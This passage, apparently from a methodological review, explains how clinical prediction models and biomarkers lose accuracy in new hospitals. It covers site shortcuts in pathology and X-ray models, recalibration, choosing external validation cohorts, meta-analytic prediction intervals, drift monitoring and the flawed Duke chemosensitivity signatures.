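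Howard and colleagues then measured how much the signature had inflated other results. They trained models to predict 58 patient and tumour characteristics and cross-validated them in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, slides from one hospital could appear in both the training and the test data. In preserved-site cross-validation, each hospital's slides were either all in the training data or all in the test data. Separating the hospitals this way lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average, and the models could no longer predict 20 of the 56 characteristics they had predicted in ordinary cross-validation.

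The losses were uneven. For genetic ancestry in breast cancer, the AUC fell from 0.798 to 0.507. Ancestry varied greatly between hospitals, so a model that recognised the hospital could guess a patient's ancestry. Performance hardly changed for oestrogen-receptor status in breast cancer and tumour grade, which have a clear basis in the tissue. Part of the average loss may not be due to shortcuts, because keeping each hospital's data together also stops the model from benefiting from any real biological pattern that occurs at only one hospital.

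Networks can easily detect an institution's signature in its slides. In *Biased data, biased AI*, features from a network trained on images of everyday objects identified, with 70% accuracy, which of more than 140 institutions a TCGA slide came from. A network with the same structure, trained to classify cancers, identified the source with more than 86% accuracy.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, building their training data the way several other teams had. They combined 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from one US hospital with 408 COVID-19 images taken from scientific papers and websites, so any difference between the two sources coincided perfectly with the diagnosis. The models did very well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays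 from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues looked for the features responsible and then altered them. Radiographers place a small marker on an X-ray to show left or right, and its style differed between the sources. When the team pasted in a marker typical of the COVID-19 images, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose more than when they pasted in random patches. Moving the patient's collarbones to the top edge of the image had the same effect.

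The researchers also tested other explanations for the gap. The Spanish hospitals had labelled images from laboratory tests, so some images labelled positive may have shown normal lungs. The researchers therefore counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. They also tried simpler models, which did no better.

External testing does not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If more men than women are infected in both, a model that predicts infection from sex alone will beat chance in each.

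### Do pathology foundation models still encode the hospital?

Most developers of models for tissue slides now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on huge numbers of unlabelled slides. The foundation model turns each small patch of an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a much smaller model predicts the diagnosis from the embeddings. A foundation model's training slides can come from many patients and laboratories, which might help it ignore differences between hospitals.

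Early tests did not support that hope. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten foundation models on 2,000 patches of five cancer types from five centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others that the model represented most similarly, then divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. A ratio above 1 means that cancer type affects the model's representations more than the centre does. Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, with a ratio of 1.2.

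The hospital also caused errors. With the model Phikon-v2, when a simple classifier chose the wrong cancer type, the closest misleading patches came from the patient's own hospital more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) turned this approach into a public benchmark, PathoROB, which covers 20 foundation models and 34 centres. On its revised scale, 1 means full robustness. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 in the first version of the work. Kömen and colleagues conclude that the available remedies reduce the risk of errors caused by the hospital but do not yet eliminate it.

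Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, confirmed that these models still encode which hospital an image came from. On 20,400 patches from the Camelyon collection, a simple classifier identified the hospital from the embeddings of 20 foundation models with a balanced accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00. It separated tumour from normal tissue about as well, at 0.93 to 0.99. A network trained on ordinary photographs also allowed the hospital to be identified with a balanced accuracy of 0.91, so the differences between hospitals are conspicuous in the images, and training on pathology slides has not removed them from the embeddings.

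Grisi and colleagues also compared the two signals patch by patch. For each patch, let d₁ be the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same tissue type from other centres, and d₂ the average distance to the five nearest with a different tissue type from the same centre. The margin is

(d₂ − d₁)/(d₂ + d₁),

which is positive when biology outweighs the hospital. The median margin was positive for 13 of the 20 models. But even for Virchow2, which tied for the highest median, 12.9% of patches had a margin of zero or less, and for the worst model 99.3% did. A good average can therefore hide a group of patients for whom the hospital dominates.

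Information about the hospital in an embedding does harm only if the final model uses it. To test this, Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on data in which centre and diagnosis were increasingly correlated. Foundation models with higher margins lost less performance, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.93 for centres in the training data and 0.64 to 0.85 for new ones. Choosing a more robust foundation model is therefore worthwhile, but it is safer to collect training data in which every hospital contributes patients with and without the disease.

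Developers can also adjust an existing foundation model. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to give similar embeddings to matching regions of the same tissue imaged with different stains and scanners. PathoROB scores rose for all seven models, to between 0.836 and 0.909. These scores are probably slightly inflated, because the team used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. The models also got better at matching tissue across stains and scanners held out of training, which is stronger evidence of robustness. Calibration got worse for several models, so a hospital would still have to check the predicted risks.

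### Finding the cause of a drop

When a biomarker performs worse in a new cohort, it makes sense to start with the checks that need no statistical modelling, because an error in the data makes every later step misleading.

The most direct way to test whether measurement differences contributed to the drop is to measure the same patients twice, for example by scanning 50 slides on both hospitals' scanners or splitting blood samples between two laboratories. Any difference in the scores then comes from the measurement. The team should also look for changed units, missing inputs and different rules for recording the outcome, and ask one group of experts to relabel the outcome for some patients from each cohort.

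To compare the patients, the team pools the two cohorts and trains a "membership model" to predict from the inputs which cohort each patient came from. An AUC near 0.5 means the model separates the cohorts no better than chance, and an AUC near 1 means they hardly overlap. A high AUC does not prove that the difference matters, because the inputs that separate the cohorts may have little to do with the outcome. A low AUC is less reassuring when the membership model is less flexible, because it can then miss real differences.

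In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual membership models are linear and can miss complicated differences. They prefer an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and then reconstruct the development patients' data. If it reconstructs a new patient's data badly, that patient is unlike the development cohort. The developers can share the autoencoder with other hospitals without sharing the original data.

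To **standardise for case mix**, the team gives more weight to the types of external patient that are more common in the development cohort, then recalculates performance. Suppose a model misclassifies 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. Its error is 8% in the development cohort, where 80% of patients are younger, and 14% in the external cohort, where 40% are. To restore the original mix, the team counts each younger external patient twice and each older one as a third of a patient. This brings the error back to 8%, so case mix explains the whole gap. If the weighted error had been 11%, half of the gap would have remained. With many inputs, the team can use the membership model's odds that a patient belongs to the development cohort as the weights. The method fails if some types of development patient are missing from the external cohort.

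A simulation provides a similar check for the AUC. The team simulates an outcome for each external patient from the model's predicted probability, calculates the AUC, and repeats this many times. The average is the AUC that a correct model would have in these patients. If the average and the observed AUC are both 0.66, the team has no reason to blame the model.

**Test the relation between predictors and outcome.** If a gap remains, the team can fit this equation to the external patients:

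log-odds of the outcome = a + b × the model's predicted log-odds.

If the model's risks are right on average across the range, a is 0 and b is 1. A value of b below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, which is typical of overfitting. The team can then let each predictor's weight differ between cohorts to see which predictors' relations to the outcome have changed. For images, the team can alter suspected shortcuts, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. Even a clear result does not prove that the disease behaves differently between cohorts, since unrecorded differences between patients can produce the same pattern.

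### Two studies of similarity between cohorts

Azizmalayeri and colleagues applied their method to 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had received a new heart valve through a catheter. They trained a model on four hospitals to predict death within 30 days, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each hospital. They measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival).

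The model did worse at four of the five hospitals than in internal validation. After the team weighted the patients to match the development hospitals, the gap shrank or disappeared at three of the four but persisted at Hospital 5. At Hospital 4, much of the extra error came from the tenth of patients who least resembled the development data. This result can lead to different decisions at different hospitals. It is reassuring for the four development hospitals, as long as they flag the occasional unusual patient, but it does not help Hospital 4, where such patients are a substantial share of those doctors must treat.

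Two problems weaken these findings. Hospital 5 had about 45 deaths among its 1,672 patients, so chance may account for some of its gap. The Brier score also tends to rise with the frequency of the outcome. A model scores 0.029 if it correctly gives every patient a 3% risk, and 0.09 if the correct risk is 10%. So if the unusual patients were more likely to die, their score would be higher even with equally good predictions.

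Bertsimas and colleagues compared whole cohorts rather than individual patients. They used data from six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan on people who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. Among patients who had surgery alone, the share alive without a recurrence after five years ranged from 22% to 62%. They trained models in each cohort and tested them in the others. They measured the difference between two cohorts with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

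Calibration was worse when two cohorts differed more. The rank correlation between divergence and calibration error was 0.614 for surgery alone and 0.738 for surgery with chemotherapy. Models trained at Johns Hopkins had an average error below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where recurrence was similarly common, but nearly 0.35 in Graz. A team that tested only in Rotterdam and Yokohama could have reported two successful external validations.

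The correlation is partly built in, because the divergence included the outcome, and a model is usually badly calibrated where the outcome is much rarer. The p-values also treat the 20 pairings in each analysis as independent, although they come from only five cohorts. The Graz result is still informative. Patients there had 1.1 liver tumours on average, against 2.9 at Johns Hopkins, so a correct model would have given them lower risks and stayed well calibrated. The calibration error was instead nearly 0.35, which suggests that the roughly seven recorded characteristics explained little of the difference in recurrence and the cohorts differed in treatment or in something unrecorded.

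Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that hospitals choose a published model from a cohort with a recurrence rate similar to their own. In each surgery-alone cohort, the model chosen this way had the best or second-best calibration. But a hospital that knows its own recurrence rate can also correct a model's average prediction directly, which may work just as well and doesn't limit its choice of model. A well-calibrated model can also be of little use. When the team applied a Graz model to patients in Cleveland, the predicted risks were about right, but nearly all lay between 20% and 45%, which would rarely help a doctor decide whom to treat.

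### Recalibrating, retraining and testing again

Recalibration keeps the model and adjusts its output, using the same equation as the test above:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

The simplest recalibration changes only a. In the earlier example, where prevalence fell from 50% to 2%, a is ln(2/98), or −3.9, and b stays at 1. Changing b as well pulls extreme predictions towards the average or pushes them away from it. If b is positive, recalibration keeps the patients in the same order, so it cannot improve the AUC.

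| Cause of the drop | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Disease rarer or more common, but with the same appearance | Change a |
| Predictions too extreme, but in the right order | Change a and b |
| More uniform patients, with correct risks | No repair needed; only new predictors could improve the ranking |
| Scanner or assay shifts all scores equally | Standardise the measurement, or recalibrate for each device |
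| Scanner or assay changes the order of patients | Standardise the measurement, or retrain on data from both devices |
| Different definition of the outcome | Relabel the outcomes and repeat the test |
| Some predictors carry a different risk | Retrain |
| Shortcut | Retrain on data in which hospital and diagnosis do not coincide |

Correcting for the wrong cause can make the predictions worse. Some methods estimate the new prevalence from the scores alone, without disease labels. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* points out that such methods assume p(x | y) has not changed, and a new scanner breaks that assumption. If the scanner raises everyone's score, the method may overestimate the prevalence and raise the predicted risks further.

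Recalibration needs far fewer patients than retraining because it estimates one or two numbers instead of thousands or millions, so a hospital should usually try it first unless the model no longer ranks patients correctly.

Either way, the altered model needs another test, because the cohort used to adjust it is now tuning data. If the team changes *a* to fit that cohort, the average predicted risk will automatically match the observed frequency there, so the match is not evidence that predictions will be accurate for new patients. When the team adjusts two numbers using several hundred outcomes, the resulting optimism is small. After retraining, it can be as large as in the original development cohort.

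Even a new cut-off counts as a change. Kulkarni recommended a higher cut-off of the ASAP liver-cancer score for Indian patients. If doctors choose the cut-off using the 1,305 people tested at the Hyderabad hospital, its sensitivity and specificity in those same people will probably be slightly too high. Later patients at the hospital could provide a fair test for use there, but a claim about India would need patients from other Indian hospitals.

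## Which cohorts count as external, and how many are enough?

Developers who have just built a score and hospitals that have just recalibrated one both need to test it on new patients. Researchers call many kinds of cohort "external", from patients who came to the same hospital a month later to patients on another continent, and a good result means something different in each.

### What each kind of cohort can reveal

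A test can expose a weakness only if the new cohort differs from the development cohort in the relevant way.

| Test cohort | What usually stays the same | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of one dataset | Hospital, equipment, period and selection rules | Overfitting |
| Later period at the same hospital | Laboratory, record system and local habits | Effects of new treatments, equipment or patients |
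| Another hospital | Health system and national guidelines | Dependence on one hospital's scanner, staff or referrals |
| Another country | The disease and often the type of hospital | Effects of other populations, risk factors and care |
| Another care setting | Often the country, sometimes the hospital | Effects of a different prevalence and case mix |

Randomly splitting one dataset does not produce an external cohort. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call the label "independent" a misnomer for such test data, because both parts come from one source. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) give an example in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. A neural network for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had an AUC of 0.78 in a random test split. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers matched the patients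 with and without fractures on age, recent falls and similar characteristics, and to 0.52 when they also matched on hospital details such as scanner model and order priority. Much of the network's apparent skill probably came from those hospital details, which the random split had preserved in the test data.

Patients from a later period at the same hospital count as an external cohort, but the strength of the test depends on how much has changed. *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms* (de Hond, Shah and colleagues, 2023) recommends this test when a hospital plans to use an algorithm that was developed there. One of the paper's examples is the 4C Mortality Score for COVID-19. Its developers used UK patients recruited up to 20 May 2020 and tested the score on patients recruited from 21 May to 29 June. A test that starts the next day and covers less than six weeks cannot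 reveal slow changes. Other researchers later ran a much broader check by testing the score in Canada and Japan.

*Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a review of cancer research, covers 56 studies with external validation. In 12 of them, the only external test used patients from a later period at a single institution, while 29 tested their algorithm on patients from both another period and another place.

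A change of care setting can matter more than a change of country, so a nearby general hospital may be a harder test for a specialist clinic's score than a similar clinic abroad. *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* describes a model that researchers moved from specialist referral centres to general hospitals. The new patients were older and had the outcome less often, and the model severely overestimated their risks. Van Calster and colleagues summarise a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, in which 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the others.

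According to *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, the test of generalisability becomes stronger as the new patients differ more from the original ones. This is true only when the model succeeds, because a score for adults that fails in teenagers may still work in other groups of adults.

### Cohorts that share too much

Two cohorts can have different names and patients but share a step that affects the result. For example, the two newer sets of cancer-microbe counts used the same TCGA sequences.

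External cohorts often share a laboratory. Suppose hospitals in five countries send their blood samples to the laboratory that developed the test. The cohorts then provide a good check of whether the score works in different patients, but not of variation between laboratories. This does not matter if the company will always run the test in its own laboratory, but if it plans to sell kits to hundreds of hospitals, it still has to show that their laboratories get the same results.

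Selection rules can have the same effect. Suppose the development and validation teams both discard the 10% of tissue slides with the worst image quality. The algorithm detects 90% of cancers on the remaining slides but would detect only 50% on the discarded ones. Both studies will report a sensitivity of 90%, but a hospital that must diagnose every patient will get 86%. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, give the real example of UK Biobank, a large research cohort that enrolled only people aged 40 to 69, so a validation there leaves a score's performance in younger and older people uncertain. A second validation in UK Biobank would not resolve that uncertainty.

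To find such overlaps, a team can list every step from the patient's arrival to the recorded outcome, including referral, exclusions, sample handling, equipment, the experts who label the outcome and the choice of healthy controls, and note which steps the two cohorts share. The validation has not tested those shared steps.

### Three views of what validation can prove

Van Calster and colleagues argue that a prediction model can never be truly validated, because patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. Even simple inputs can depend on who records them. In one study of ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0% to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because clinicians disagreed about the definition.

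Van Calster and colleagues' clearest evidence is a model for predicting death in hospital from COVID-19, which researchers tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but the researchers expected the AUC in a new cohort to be between 0.63 and 0.87, and the number of deaths to be between 0.23 and 1.89 times the number predicted. A single validation would have produced only one result from within these ranges. Van Calster and colleagues also oppose some journals' rule that a paper on a new model must include an external validation, because the rule encourages researchers to report one favourable setting.

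Taken literally, "never validated" also describes every drug and blood test, since nobody checks those in every hospital either. It therefore cannot be a reason to reject a particular score. The useful part of the argument is that researchers should measure how much performance varies, because the variation is sometimes small enough to ignore.

*Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) starts from the intended use and argues that a model can be "valid for" a particular population and setting but never simply valid. Its example is T-MACS, a model developed in Manchester to diagnose heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. A London hospital that wants to use T-MACS needs results from its own patients. Researchers have also tested the model in Australia and New Zealand, but those results are of little help to the London hospital, though they would be valuable to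 one in Sydney.

On this view, a large and careful internal validation may be sufficient if a hospital develops a model only for its own patients. Internal validation measures μ + b, the average performance across hospitals plus the development hospital's own difference from it, which is exactly what the hospital needs to know. A company that sells a score widely needs to know μ and how much b varies. The argument fails if the dataset contains an error that real use would not reproduce, such as the faulty normalisation in the microbiome study. It also weakens with time, and Sperrin and colleagues acknowledge that some time always passes between validation and use.

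*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) goes further and proposes replacing external validation with recurring local validation. Each hospital would test the model on its own patients before using it, then repeat the test regularly. Where possible, the hospital would first test the model on old records, then run it in "silent mode", recording its predictions without showing them to doctors. The hospital would use the results to adjust the model.

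Youssef and colleagues point to the Epic Sepsis Model. The developer reported AUCs of 0.73 to 0.83 from three health systems, but later studies at other hospitals found 0.60 to 0.64. The developer has since said it will adapt a new version to each hospital. Youssef and colleagues also argue that some models should not transfer. They would question how a readmission model could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, given the differences in patients, care and record-keeping. In a shorter version of the argument, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, they add that doctors in different hospitals respond differently to the same output, so only a local test can measure its usefulness.

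### Objections to relying on local tests

Small hospitals often lack enough data to test a model locally. Suppose a hospital sees 400 relevant patients a year, of whom 20 have the outcome, and measures an AUC of 0.80. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.68 to 0.92, so the hospital cannot tell a good score from a mediocre one. Testing in silent mode would also take more than five years for a score that predicts cancer recurrence within five years. Youssef and colleagues reply that even small amounts of local data help to adapt a model, and that borrowing results from a similar hospital is risky because nobody has a validated measure of similarity. Both points are fair, but a hospital that uses its few patients to adapt the model has none left to test the adapted version.

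Success at one hospital is also poor evidence that a product will work at another. If 100 hospitals each test a product and keep the results private, the next hospital cannot learn from them, and regulators cannot use them to judge the product before it is sold. Local results are much more useful when hospitals publish them, because together they amount to an external validation at many sites.

The most difficult objection is that once doctors start using the score, their treatment changes the outcomes used to validate it. Suppose a correct model assigns a 40% risk of a dangerous complication to 200 patients and a 5% risk to another 800. Without treatment, there would be 80 complications in the first group and 40 in the second. Doctors now treat everyone in the high-risk group, which halves their complications to 40. The model then appears to overestimate their risk twofold, and its sensitivity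 appears to have fallen from 67% (80 of 120) to 50% (40 of 80), even though the model hasn't changed. A more effective treatment would make the model look even worse. If the hospital then recalibrates the high-risk group to 20%, doctors may stop treating these patients, and the complications will return.

A diagnostic score can look better than it is when doctors order more scans for patients with a positive result. They find more disease in those patients, while disease in patients with a negative result may go unnoticed.

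Silent mode avoids both distortions because doctors do not see the predictions. But it runs before deployment, and the repeated tests that Youssef and colleagues want take place afterwards. Van Calster and colleagues describe the same difficulty: nobody can observe how a treated patient would have fared without the treatment. Recording who received which treatment helps but does not fully solve the problem. In *From bedside to bench*, Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) agree that no tool is ever "fully validated" and that researchers must repeat external validation as patients and care change. They also warn that validation after deployment brings its own challenges.

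According to all three views, no model is valid everywhere, and the views are compatible in practice. Local testing gives the best evidence about one hospital, if that hospital has enough patients. Everyone else has to rely on results from other hospitals.

### Leaving out one site at a time

Developers with data from several hospitals might be tempted to set one aside for external validation. Collins and colleagues recommend using all the data, through a procedure called internal-external cross-validation:

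1. Leave out one hospital.
2. Repeat every modelling step, including feature selection and tuning, on the other hospitals.
3. Test the resulting model on the hospital left out, and record its AUC and calibration with their confidence intervals.
4. Repeat until each hospital has been the test hospital once.
5. Build the final model on the data from all the hospitals.

Another option is to train the model on all the hospitals but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. As in preserved-site cross-validation, the model cannot benefit from features that identify the hospital. Each hospital also gets its own result, which shows where the model does badly. Chekroud and colleagues did the same with clinical trials, training on four and testing on the fifth.

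The ISARIC 4C model predicts deterioration in adults with COVID-19, and its dataset covered 74,944 patients from nine UK regions. When each region was left out in turn, the AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.77, with a pooled estimate of 0.76. This is strong evidence that the model did not depend on one region. But all the data came from one country during one pandemic, so we can't assume that the AUC would vary as little elsewhere or later.

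As with nested cross-validation, nobody tests the final model, so the locked version still needs an external validation.

### Combining results from several cohorts

Suppose five hospitals test the same locked score and find AUCs of 0.73, 0.77, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.87, each with a standard error of 0.02. Chance alone is unlikely to produce such large differences. A random-effects model allows the true AUC to vary between hospitals. The research plan *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia* expresses it in two lines:

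Yₖ ~ Normal(μₖ, σₖ²)

μₖ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here Yₖ is the AUC observed in cohort k, μₖ is the true AUC there and σₖ is the standard error. The average of the true AUCs is μ, and τ is their standard deviation between cohorts. The calculation for the five hospitals runs as follows:

1. The variance of the five observed AUCs is 0.0029. Sampling error explains 0.02² = 0.0004 of it. The remaining 0.0025 is τ², so τ is 0.05.
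2. Each cohort gets a weight of 1/(σₖ² + τ²). The weights are equal here, so the estimate of μ is the simple average, 0.80.
3. The standard error of that average is √(0.0029/5), or 0.024.
4. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.024, or about 0.75 to 0.85.
5. The 95% prediction interval for a new hospital is 0.80 ± 3.18 × √(0.05² + 0.024²), or about 0.62 to 0.98.

The multiplier in step 5 is 3.18 instead of 1.96 because five cohorts give only a rough estimate of τ. It comes from the t distribution with k − 2 = 3 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of cohorts. Many statisticians would also widen the confidence interval with so few cohorts. The Hartung-Knapp method, which also uses a t distribution, gives a confidence interval of about 0.73 to 0.87.

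A hospital deciding whether to use the score should look at the prediction interval, because its own AUC could be anywhere from poor to nearly perfect even though the average AUC is fairly certain. Under the same model, the chance of an AUC below 0.70 at a new hospital is about 8%, which may be easier to use in a decision than the interval. Both figures apply only to comparable hospitals, so an interval calculated from five university hospitals does not apply to a rural clinic. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, a review of heart-disease models, describes the prediction interval as a range for future validations similar to those already included.

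With a little more variation, this method would have put the upper limit above 1 instead of at 0.98, and an AUC cannot exceed 1. Researchers therefore usually convert each AUC to a logit, ln[AUC/(1 − AUC)], do the calculation with the logits, and convert the results back. Converting the summary figures above gives a prediction interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.92. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026) gives a second reason for the conversion, which is that it brings the distribution of AUCs between studies closer to normal.

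Readers also need to check what the reviewers pooled. *Risk prediction models for prolonged postoperative opioid use* reports an average AUC of 0.794, with a confidence interval of 0.751 to 0.832 and a prediction interval of 0.512 to 0.934. These figures resemble the invented ones but combine 35 estimates from different models, some tested only internally. The prediction interval is wide partly because some models perform better than others, so it does not show how much a single model's AUC would vary between hospitals.

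### How many cohorts are enough?

A result from one cohort may be all a hospital needs if the cohort consists of its own recent patients, but it gives no information about variation between hospitals.

A single external validation can be misleading. In *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model*, van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,603 external validations of 469 cardiovascular models. Half of the models had only one validation, and 15% had five or more. The first external validation of CRUSADE, a heart-disease score, found an AUC of 0.82, with a confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.87. After eight more validations, the average AUC was 0.69, with a confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.76, entirely below the first interval. The prediction interval for a new setting ran from 0.50 to 0.89.

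For a typical model in the collection, τ was about 0.055. With a τ of 0.05, the prediction interval can't be narrower than about ±0.10, however many cohorts researchers add. The next table shows this for the invented score, assuming the average AUC stays at 0.80, τ at 0.05 and each cohort's standard error at 0.02.

| Number of cohorts | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval for a new hospital |
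|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.74–0.86 | Wider than the whole scale |
| 5 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.62–0.98 |
| 10 | 0.77–0.83 | 0.68–0.92 |
| 20 | 0.78–0.82 | 0.69–0.91 |
| 50 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.70–0.90 |

Most of the improvement comes between three and ten cohorts, but the estimate of τ remains rough for longer. If five cohorts give an estimate of 0.05, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.03 to 0.15. With 20 cohorts, the range is about 0.04 to 0.08.

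The number of cohorts needed depends on the claim. Two or three can expose a serious failure but can't measure how much performance varies between cohorts. Five is about the minimum for a rough estimate of that variation, and a company that wants to promise similar performance across a country should aim for 10 to 20. The cohorts also have to differ in the respects the claim covers. Twenty hospitals that use one brand of scanner don't test whether the biomarker works on other brands, and ten hospitals in one country don't test whether performance differs between countries.

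When there are fewer than five cohorts, the usual software often estimates τ as zero, because sampling error alone could explain the differences. The prediction interval then becomes far too narrow. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found that using the values of τ from the whole collection as a starting point made the intervals much more reliable. Developers of a new biomarker could do the same, with some caution, because the collection covers cardiovascular models published up to 2015, and scores from slides or scans may vary more or less between hospitals than those models do.

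The same reasoning shows how a small hospital can combine its own result with results from elsewhere. Suppose it measures an AUC of 0.68 with a standard error of 0.06, while the five earlier cohorts predict 0.80 for a new hospital, with a standard deviation of 0.055. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives a best estimate of about 0.74, with an interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.82. This is more precise than the local result alone, so replacing external validation entirely with local validation would be a mistake. The calculation treats τ as known, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

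### Drift and when to test again

A score can become less accurate at a hospital where it once worked well. Van Calster and colleagues describe EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers checked it on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, but the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. Surgeons may have become willing to operate on sicker patients because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved.

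Throughout the period, the AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed that the predictions rose from about 1.4 to 2.7 times the true risk. Models for predicting kidney injury at US veterans' hospitals, built on patients from 2003 and tested on patients up to 2012, showed the same pattern. Their AUC stayed near 0.75, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. Monitoring should therefore always include calibration.

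Events such as a new scanner, a changed laboratory method, a software update or a new standard treatment justify a new test immediately. Between such events, the hospital can check the inputs and scores every week, since staff can detect a sudden change in the share of positive results without waiting for outcomes. Such a change does not prove that accuracy has fallen, but it helps staff decide what to investigate.

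Checks against outcomes must wait until enough outcomes have accumulated. If a hospital expects 100 cases a year, the annual count will vary by about 20% in either direction by chance, so a yearly check can detect only departures larger than that. A monthly check, with about eight expected cases, could detect only departures of roughly 70% or more. Frequent checks also bring back the problem of multiple testing. A hospital that tests every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the score has not changed.

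## How should a validation study be designed, and how large must it be?

Even with a well-chosen cohort, a team can bias the result by adjusting the model after seeing the data or by excluding difficult cases. A study can also miss a serious fault in the model if the cohort is too small. Both problems are easiest to prevent before the first patient enrols.

### Stating the use and locking the model

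The team first writes down what the score is for. For a hypothetical blood test, it might write, "In adults over 50 referred by their family doctor with bowel symptoms, a score of 0.30 or more at the first hospital visit identifies those who need an urgent colonoscopy." This specifies who is eligible, when staff take the blood and what counts as a positive result.

*Hemodynamic biomarkers in symptomatic intracranial atherosclerotic stenosis* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of blood-flow measurements in narrowed brain arteries, lists six things to specify before validation: the target patients, the time and conditions of measurement, the algorithm and quality checks for each component, the rule for combining the components, the amount of missing data allowed, and the intended use. The limit on missing data is easy to forget, but without it a team can decide afterwards which patients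 with incomplete data to drop.

Next, the team locks the model, including the laboratory method that supplies its inputs. In *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023), Chen, Lu and Simonetti, who all worked at the FDA, advise locking the algorithm before anyone collects or unmasks the test data, and keeping those data from its developers. The team then registers its analysis plan, which guards against later choosing whichever analysis gives the best result.

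### The Duke University signatures

A case at Duke University shows what can happen when researchers skip these steps. In 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that gene activity in a tumour could predict which chemotherapy drugs would work against it. They used the NCI-60, a panel of human cancer cell lines whose response to each chemotherapy drug is public, and proceeded as follows:

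1. Choose the cell lines most sensitive and most resistant to a drug.
2. Find the genes whose activity differs most between the two groups.
3. Build a model from those genes and apply it to patients' tumours.

They reported success with seven drugs. A later paper suggested that the method might have raised the response rate in a group of breast-cancer patients from 44% to 70%.

Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to use the method, so the statisticians Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes tried to reproduce it. They could not, as they reported in *Microarrays* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2007), a letter to the journal. Among other problems, the published gene lists were off by one row, so each entry named the gene probe next to the correct one. In reply, Potti (2007) blamed a software problem for the shifted lists but argued that Baggerly and Coombes had not followed the method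 precisely.

The statisticians then worked backwards from the published figures and data files to find out what the Duke team had actually done. The table shows the main errors that Baggerly and Coombes (2009) reported in *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines*.

| Signature | Errors |
|---|---|
| Doxorubicin | "Sensitive" and "resistant" swapped in the training data; only 84 of 122 test samples distinct, some of them carrying both labels |
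| Cisplatin | Gene list off by one row; four entries that the team's own software did not produce |
| Pemetrexed | Gene list off by one row; "sensitive" and "resistant" swapped |
| Cyclophosphamide, within a drug combination | Reported AUC of 0.943; closest reconstruction gave 0.348 |
| Temozolomide | Published figure identical to the one for cisplatin |

The swapped labels were the most dangerous error, because a signature trained on them would recommend a drug to the patients least likely to benefit. The four unexplained cisplatin entries were also troubling, because the Duke paper had cited those genes as evidence that the signature made biological sense. The array that supplied the data did not measure two of them.

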